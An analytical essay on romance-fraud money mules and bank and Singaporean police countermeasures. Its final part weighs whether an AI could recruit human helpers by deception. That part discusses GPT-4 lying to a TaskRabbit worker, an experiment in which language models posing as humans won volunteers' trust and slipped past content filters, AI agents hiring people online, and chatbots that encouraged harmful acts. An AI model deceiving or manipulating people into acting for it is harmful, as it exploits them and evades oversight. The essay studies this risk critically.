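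Questions and warnings probably work better when they fit the story that the customer believes. Kathryn's bank warned her about an investment, which only confused her because she thought she had a job. She then borrowed £40,000 and lost it. Staff told Rachel that the account which had paid her didn't match her former colleague's details. She confronted him, and his evasive answers made her more suspicious. A romance-fraud victim could also check a specific fact like this, whereas she may already have an answer to a general warning about online dating.

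Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that asking questions also helps them distinguish unwitting mules from knowing ones. Unwitting mules tend to reply and send screenshots of their conversations, while those who seem to know what they are doing often ignore the bank or keep changing their story. This test could fail in romance fraud, because a victim may lie to protect someone she loves. Kimball gave two companies false explanations, and it is still unclear whether she knew that her partner did not exist.

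### Frozen accounts

A bank can freeze an account without persuading anyone, which protects the money still in it. But the mule can open another account elsewhere, and fraudsters often tell romance-fraud victims to do this. Kimball carried on after one of her banks closed her account.

Freezes also hurt people who would have stopped if someone had explained the problem. Andrea, who had moved £300,000 for a colleague as a favour, couldn't access her salary for about a month. Harry's bank closed his account by email without giving a reason. When another bank turned him down, he looked at his credit report and found the phrase "misuse of facilities", which he didn't understand. Someone in Harry's position can't learn much from this, and a romance-fraud victim might accept the fraudster's explanation for it.

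Losing an account can be dangerous for mules who work for gangs. A support worker described a young man whose gang stabbed him when he refused to do other work after he could no longer bank for them.

Singapore has tried to stop mules from moving to another bank. Under its Facility Restriction Framework, people whom police have warned, fined or charged over mule offences may face limits on banking and mobile phone lines, according to the Singapore Police Force (2026). So may people under investigation whom the police consider a risk. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that the restrictions now extend to opening cryptocurrency accounts and to using the national digital identity service to open bank accounts or register companies. Fraudsters ask romance-fraud victims to do much the same things.

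AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026) describes a law that Singapore's parliament passed in September 2026 to strengthen these powers. Police can have a suspected mule's account disabled for up to 30 days, extendable once by up to 30 more. They can also restrict her use of services, generally for a year the first time and for up to three years if she reoffends or poses a higher risk. Under the longer restriction she can still receive her salary and use a bank branch, but not online banking or cash machines. This may also help because she will have to explain each transfer to a clerk, as Barry did.

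CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament debating the bill worried that innocent people could lose access to their accounts. Goh Pei Ming, the minister responsible for it, replied that people could appeal to the police and apply for money to live on. He also pointed out that the money in a mule's account may belong to other victims.

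It is too early to say how much these restrictions reduce fraud. The police list the framework among several reasons why reported scams fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026. But over the same period, losses from business email compromise almost tripled, to S$57.3 million, and cases rose from 156 to 262. That kind of fraud relies on mule accounts more than most others do. Some of the money may have gone to accounts abroad, which Singapore's restrictions don't cover.

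### Singapore's orders for victims who won't believe the police

Another Singaporean law, the Protection from Scams Act, applies to victims rather than suspected mules. When the government introduced it, The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) called the measures intrusive and possibly the first of their kind in the world. The minister Sun Xueling argued that existing safeguards were inadequate because victims usually make the transfers themselves. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that her examples included a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

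The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes a law, in force since July 2025, that lets police officers order banks to block a victim's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. They can do this if an officer reasonably believes that she is about to send money to a fraudster and other attempts to convince her have failed. She can apply to the police for money to cover bills and daily expenses. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of about six months. The wording seems broad enough to cover a victim who is about to forward stolen money, though the law's main purpose is to protect people's own savings.

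The police had issued only 12 orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, and the other two had reached the six-month limit. The ministry didn't say whether those two people had accepted that they had been scammed or had started paying again. The orders presumably saved money while they lasted, but there is little evidence yet that they change anyone's mind.

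Twelve is a small number compared with the 373 "internet love scams" that victims reported in the first half of 2026 alone. A last resort should be rare, and the police usually intervene in other ways. They estimate that contacting victims during frauds of all kinds prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the same six months. The estimate depends on how much those victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can know.

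The main objection to the orders is that adults should be free to spend their own money, even foolishly. Appeals also go to the head of the police force that issued the order, and his decision is final. One MP asked whether banks could set transaction limits or let regular bill payments continue, so that victims wouldn't have to apply for each withdrawal. The ministry said this would require major changes to the banks' systems and would not be a priority. Ten of the 12 people had asked for living expenses, and the police had approved all ten.

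The objection about freedom is much weaker when the victim is also a mule, because the money she is moving is not her own. If the police had blocked Kimball's accounts when an officer first warned her in January 2023, they might have stopped much of the $3.49 million she moved afterwards. A temporary block also seems easier to justify than prosecuting her later for ignoring the warning.

### Family and friends

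Singapore's police can extend an order to gain time to enlist the victim's relatives, who may be more persuasive than an officer. The evidence on whether family and friends can persuade victims is mixed. Josh's parents stopped him before he sent the money, but Fortune reports that everyone in Jean Booth's life warned her for months and she kept paying. Kimball's friends told her early on that Joe Hart was lying or wasn't real.

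Josh already had doubts and asked for advice, but Booth and Kimball heard warnings while they were attached to the men. Relatives may therefore do better by making it easy for a victim to raise a doubt than by trying to win the argument straight away. Families who succeed early leave no court record, so the published cases probably make relatives look less effective than they are.

Denise suggested to AARP that it is a warning sign when the person directing the transfers refuses to answer questions about them. A relative could pass this on, and the victim could then test her lover herself without first having to accept that he is a fraud. The test won't catch every fraudster, since some give false explanations, as Hart did when Kimball questioned him.

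Relatives can also give practical help. After Leanne escaped, her stepfather helped her call the bank, which reimbursed some of the money her partner had stolen and froze his account.

### Helplines

A victim who has nobody to confide in could call a helpline. The U.S. Department of Justice runs one for people aged 60 or over, where case managers help callers report fraud. But a mule who reports may incriminate herself, so she might want confidential advice first. One respondent to the Home Office survey wanted mules to be able to report anonymously, since fear of blackmail or the authorities can keep them from getting out. This is evidence that people want such a service, but not that it would get mules to stop.

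Linda's experience shows that mules also need to know whom to call. She couldn't reach her bank in the evening, so the next morning she tried Citizens Advice, a general advice charity. It sent her to Acas, which advises on employment disputes, and Acas sent her to Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service. Action Fraud told her to call her bank and the police. The recruiters were threatening her throughout and demanding the rest of the money, and someone less determined might have given up and paid.

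Jeffreson and colleagues note that the UK government's Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029 includes priorities for tackling financial exploitation linked to "exploitative money laundering", but their interviews suggest that banks, police and charities disagree about which mules count as exploited. A support worker described a lonely romance-fraud victim, referred for help by a bank, who kept moving money even after the bank warned that this meant becoming an accessory to crime. The worker's organisation decided that the victim was now a perpetrator, so it ended its support and suggested another organisation. The victim lost someone outside the relationship who might eventually have persuaded them to stop. Jeffreson and colleagues suggest that support services could help mules regardless of how much the mules knew.

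## Whether an AI could get physical help the same way

An AI program can write to people but can't carry a suitcase or collect a parcel. A fraudster on another continent has much the same problem and solves it by getting someone else to act for him. People who worry about advanced AI have long suggested that a program could do the same.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent program that orders materials from laboratories by email and then needs one person to combine them. The program might pay this person, blackmail them or fool them with a story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could recruit human helpers through social manipulation.

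In 2023, testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had set up the task and helped the model with it, so the episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a convenient lie, but not that it would have looked for a helper on its own.

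Romance fraud provides a much longer record of what people will do for someone they know only through messages and calls. The argument that an AI could get help in the same way has five premises:

1. An AI without a body needs people for some physical acts.
2. Contact at a distance has been enough to make people act for a stranger.
3. An AI can build the necessary trust.
4. The acts it obtained this way would be useful to it.
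5. Deception would be worth using even though help can simply be bought.

All five premises could be true of an AI with no aim of recruiting helpers. They would still matter, because a person could direct it to recruit them.

### Premise 1: what an AI needs people for

Forwarding parcels is the only errand fraudsters give romance victims that always requires someone at an address. A program could do most of the others online, but it would often need a legal identity, because banks open accounts for people and organisations, and an AI has no passport. An AI may therefore need to use someone's identity as well as get their physical help.

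Some evidence of demand comes from RentAHuman.ai, a website built for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to hire people. It opened in February 2026, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed 303 tasks from its first weeks. One task, posted by an account called "Clawdia", was to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at an exact time with a cold soft drink. Another, from an account called "Claude", was to photograph a glacier and attach the GPS location. A third offered $90 for a robot shell design, with the explanation "I need a body." All three were posted through a connection designed for AI software, though a person could have been giving the instructions.

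Workers could do most of the site's tasks without going anywhere. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 14 of the 303 tasks, or about 5%, that required a worker to be at a particular place. (Their figure of 8.3% seems to be a share of the 168 tasks that were still open.) Even the robot shell was a design job that someone could do at a desk.

An AI could also get many physical things done as an ordinary customer. Shops deliver, courier firms collect, and factories make parts to order. The AI would still need people to do this work, but they would be doing their normal jobs, and it would not have to win their trust. Better robots would reduce its need for people.

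An AI would most clearly need a cooperative individual, as a fraudster does, for services that businesses won't sell to an unknown customer. For example, reputable couriers won't carry an unexamined bag through customs for a stranger, and banks won't let a stranger use a customer's name.

### Premise 2: whether contact at a distance is enough

The New Jersey mail carrier and Glenda Seim both handled criminal money for people they had never met. Strangers have also sent people abroad with hidden drugs, and callers have apparently talked others into arson. Lo-Letha Toland-Hall was responding to a request in an app when she drove to the house where she died.

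These cases show that remote contact can be enough, but not that it usually is. Fraudsters approach many people and keep the ones who respond. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, mostly trafficking survivors forced to work in scam compounds. Workers asked new contacts about their jobs, families and investments, and dropped those who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts.

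This filtering works for a fraudster because almost anyone with a bank account will do. It works badly for an AI that needs a particular person. Suppose one stranger in 100 enters a long online relationship, and 14% of those can be persuaded to move money, as in Huhn's small sample. Then 10,000 approaches would produce

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.14 = 14 helpers.

If the AI instead needed someone who could enter a building where 50 people work, it could expect

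50 × 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.07 helpers.

The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the 14% figure is uncertain. A program that studied the 50 people closely might also do better than a mass mailing. But it is much easier to find one willing person among thousands than to persuade a particular person.

Some of the known cases also involved in-person contact, since someone had to hand the drug couriers their bags. A program could send flowers through a florist, but it would already need another helper to give drugs to a courier.

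### Premise 3: whether an AI can build the trust

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers contact strangers and sort them in the Hook stage, then spend weeks or months building trust in the Line stage. In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations.

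All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. But nobody described a compound where software ran the whole Line stage by itself. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models, and that bosses kept the Sinker stage for their most skilled people because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

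Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust without a worker choosing what to send. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mainly from a university community, and 22 finished. Each volunteer agreed to spend a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were people. One partner was a member of the university who had received six hours of training. The other was a program built on two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with delays and small typing errors to make it seem human.

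Each partner had a fictional personality and a seven-day agenda based on real fraudsters' playbooks. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

Afterwards, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher for reliability, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076).

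### Why the 46% needs caution

The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. Since every volunteer met both partners, a proper test would compare the number who complied only with the model to the number who complied only with the person.

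The result suggests that the model was more persuasive than the person, but the difference could easily be luck. If all four people who installed the person's app also installed the model's, then six installed only the model's app and none installed only the person's, and a standard test (McNemar's) gives p = 0.03. If none of the four installed both, then ten installed only the model's and four only the person's, and p = 0.18. Unless all four installed both, p is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

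The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, which some people may simply have preferred. The researchers acknowledge that the human partners were a weak standard of comparison. They were beginners doing this as part of their regular jobs, whereas workers in a compound have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas.

Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. It was always available to talk and responded with interest to everything. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive", much as one of Whitty's interviewees described her suitor's messages. As with the mules in Huhn's data, it is hard to tell whether talking more made people more compliant or whether they wrote more to the partner they already liked.

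Volunteers accepted simple excuses for some of the model's obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice. One volunteer asked the model's persona whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

After Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, but guessing would produce a score that good less than once in 10,000 tries. The partners must have differed in ways people could use once they knew to look. A warning that a new online friend might be a program could therefore help, at least for people willing to consider it.

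### The filters that caught nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the companies' safeguards would have stopped such a program. They instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to maintain a human persona, then asked each model five ordinary questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

Next, the researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three content filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%. But they judged every flag to be a mistake, such as affectionate teasing labelled as harassment, so by their count the filters correctly flagged none of the dialogues.

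The dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so they contained little that a filter would flag. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of a set of fake tax scams, which are full of threats and demands. It might also have flagged a later request to move money. But a fraudster usually presents that request as a favour between partners, and a filter that examines one message at a time would have trouble telling it from a genuine favour.

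### What a week of chatting leaves out

Installing an app takes almost no effort, while a money mule risks debt and prison. Fraudsters often spend far longer than a week gaining a victim's trust. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have kept the interest of a stranger who was free to ignore it.

The researchers also did much of the planning, including writing the agenda, inventing the personalities and choosing the request. They showed that a model could carry out a deception someone else had designed, but not that it would design one itself.

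Some of the study's limits suggest that it understated what an AI could do. The volunteers were mostly well educated and probably knew more about technology than the average victim. The program was restricted to text, and the models behind it are now old. It relied on daily summaries and the last 20 messages for memory, which may be why it forgot a name. Newer models can process much longer conversations at once.

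Few romance-fraud complaints to the FBI mention AI, though many victims may not have recognised it. There is good evidence that an AI could win ordinary friendliness and small favours from people. The best evidence that it could win months of devotion, or get someone to commit a serious crime, comes from people who knew they were talking to a chatbot.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for help with shopping, travel and video games. His marriage was breaking up. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, he soon switched to a voice version and came to regard the chatbot as his wife. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026.

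Joel Gavalas alleges that in late September, Gemini sent his son to a storage centre near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as the chatbot's body. The son was also to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence. No truck came. On 1 October, according to the suit, Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code, which didn't work.

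Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the suit, Gavalas believed he had been chosen to free a sentient AI from "digital captivity". The complaint doesn't include full transcripts, but the Wall Street Journal reviewed some, and To Vima carries its report. The sources support different parts of the story:

| Point | Source |
|---|---|
| Gavalas went to the storage centre with knives and no truck came | The suit, and what Gavalas told the chatbot |
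| Gemini several times described itself as a language model engaged in role play, after which the story resumed | Transcripts reviewed by the Wall Street Journal |
| When Gavalas asked whether it was role play, Gemini answered no | The suit |
| Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline "many times" | Google; the reviewed transcripts include a couple of referrals in the last conversation |
| Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it | The suit |
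| Google is legally responsible for his death | Undecided when Google last argued for dismissal |

Google described the conversations as fantasy role play. It said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that AI models "are not perfect" (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). In July 2026, Google was asking the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model can't be the basis for this kind of claim (MLex, 2026, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*).

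If the account of the trips is accurate, Gavalas twice drove about 90 minutes on an errand for a chatbot after less than two months of conversation. Unlike the volunteers in the experiment, he knew it was an AI, but he seems to have wrongly believed that it was conscious, in love with him and trapped. So a program may not need to pose as a human lover to get someone to act.

The case is poor evidence that the chatbot had a plan, because there was apparently no robot to collect and the door code didn't work. By contrast, the people who used Maria Exposto as a drug courier had arranged for a man in China to hand her a real bag. Gemini's instructions make more sense as the next episode of a story than as steps towards getting a body. Joel Gavalas's own lawyers blame the product's design, which they say prioritized following instructions and staying in character over safety.

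Real addresses made the story more convincing. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Wall Street Journal that if there had been no building at the location, Gavalas might have realised the story was a fantasy. A chatbot can add real details to a false story with no extra effort, whereas a fraudster has to invent details that will hold up when someone searches for them.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and other cases

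A British court has already dealt with a man who acted after bonding with a chatbot. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. That month, he had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual, with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he described his purpose, it encouraged him.

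Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and two other charges. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to start in a psychiatric hospital. The messages were evidence in court, so there is no real dispute that the chatbot encouraged him.

But he came up with the plan himself, and Sarai agreed with it. He wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919, and had earlier applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. His case is therefore weaker evidence than Gavalas's that a chatbot can get people to carry out tasks for it, but better evidence that a chatbot's approval can leave a dangerous intention in place and perhaps strengthen it.

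Other lawsuits allege a similar pattern. O'Brien reports one claiming that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother. However, Soelberg did not kill her as a favour to the chatbot.

Chatbots have so many users that a few terrible cases are weak evidence of how likely any one person is to obey. Chail was seriously ill, according to the court, and Gavalas had severe delusions, according to his father. People in that condition would be unpredictable helpers, so an AI could not count on them to do a particular job.

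### Premise 4: how useful the help would be

Most of what romance victims do for fraudsters is simple. For example, the people who deceived Paul Frampton, a particle physicist, had him carry a suitcase.

That record may reflect what fraudsters ask for more than what victims would be willing to do. Fraudsters want money, so they rarely ask for anything else. Nobody knows how many victims would have used their professional skills or access at work if the false lover had asked. Skilled people can be deceived as easily as anyone, but a technician is more likely to see what is wrong with an odd request about her own field than with one about banking.

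The help is also unreliable. Banks close the accounts, and all nine of the former mules in the Home Office study had stopped within a month. An AI with a plan of many steps would therefore need spare people. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each done by a different helper, and each helper has an 80% chance of doing the job. The plan works with a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

With two helpers for each step, either of whom is enough, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the plan works with a probability of

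0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

But each extra helper is another person who might go to the police. If every helper has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports the plan rises from about 40% with ten people to 64% with twenty. This assumes that helpers report independently, which is generous, since one news story or police warning could alert several at once. A fraudster can tolerate these odds because each victim is a separate source of money, so if he loses one mule, he loses an account but can carry on with the others.

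Victims' help would be most valuable to an AI for getting money and legal identities, which are also the best-documented uses of such help. Lori Kimball alone moved millions of dollars. An AI with funds, a company and a bank account could then openly hire people for almost anything else, and would no longer need a false romance.

### Premise 5: whether deception beats paying

RentAHuman suggests that hiring people might be easy. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of around $1 million.

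In the study, 99 tasks (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post tasks without using the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI posted them by itself, because a person can write a script or tell an agent what to post. But the timing suggests automation, since the median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts from the web page. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds.

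Some tasks asked workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses to refer to itself. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign that software wrote the posts. It also suggests that the software was badly set up, since a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own computer.

The researchers sorted the tasks they considered abusive into six kinds:

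| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under somebody else's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login security | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passwords |
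| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

Mehta and Deshkumar write that all these services were available for a median of $25, but that figure covers every task, including the legitimate ones, and most of the abusive kinds were cheaper. The number of abusive tasks is also uncertain. The six kinds total 35 tasks, but the researchers counted 51 when they tested rules for screening the site. Some of the 35 look harmless, such as the soft drink request in Barcelona, which the researchers included because of what similar requests could be used for.

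One listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Romance fraudsters spend months persuading people like Denise to provide something similar.

### Paid and deceived helpers compared

| | Paid | Deceived by a false lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A median of $25 per worker on RentAHuman; 20% or more for one professional launderer | Little or no pay, but a long conversation with each target |
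| Speed | A median of 29 applications per task | Two weeks to more than a year before the first request for money in Whitty's interviews |
| Secrecy | The website has a record, but workers may not know the purpose | Private messages, which relatives, banks and police may later see |
| Persistence | Usually ends with the task or the pay | Sometimes lasts through years of warnings |

Paying is much faster, though an application doesn't always lead to completed work. Requesters on RentAHuman had filled at most 295 of the 12,049 places their tasks offered, or 2.4%. The site was new, so it may have had many curious visitors and few serious employers.

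The cost of deception depends on how cheaply a program can talk. Huhn's sample had about seven relationships for every mule. That is a lot of work for a fraudster who has to type every message, but a program can hold many conversations at once. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to eventually make AI cheaper than trafficked workers. Even then, a program that needed a parcel collected today would do better to pay someone than to deceive them.

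When someone hires through a website, the company that runs it can see every post. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules would have flagged 52 tasks, only one of them by mistake. They wrote the rules after reading those tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful poster could reword a request to avoid them. But a romance fraudster's messages don't go through any such check, and the victim may hide them from her family out of embarrassment.

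Deception has a clear advantage over payment in keeping a person involved. A paid worker has no reason to continue after a bank closes her account, whereas Kimball kept moving money despite warnings from almost everyone she dealt with. Someone in love may also do things that few people would do for $25, such as carrying a suitcase across a border. This advantage would matter most to an AI that needed one person to keep taking risks for months.

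Besides paying honestly or feigning love, an employer can pay someone and lie about the purpose of the work, or not mention it. The callers in Ohio did this when they sent Toland-Hall to collect a package. Workers on RentAHuman also see their own instructions but not the larger plan. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used programmatic channels, so workers couldn't tell whether software had hired them.

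An employer can also promise money and not pay. One researcher applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no accepted worker. Some requesters may have closed tasks they no longer wanted, but others may have got the work for nothing, like the operators of reshipping sites who dismissed people just before payday.

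### Which premises stand

Premise 2 is the most secure, provided the helper can be almost anyone, because remote contact alone has repeatedly been enough to get people to act. Premise 1 holds for acts that require a body or a legal identity and that ordinary businesses won't perform for a fee.

Premise 3 is probably true of today's models for small favours, and plausible but unproven for crimes that require months of trust. Someone could test it further by running the WhatsApp experiment for longer, with the AI and experienced human partners making the same request, although no ethics board would allow that request to be a real crime.

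Premise 4 holds for money, accounts and simple errands. There is little evidence that deceived people would provide skilled or dependable work, partly because fraudsters have rarely asked for it.

Premise 5 is the weakest. For most jobs, an AI could find a paid worker sooner than it could make someone fall in love, and it could mislead that worker about the purpose. A false romance would be worth the trouble mainly when the AI needed someone who would continue even after the bank, the police and their own family had told them to stop.
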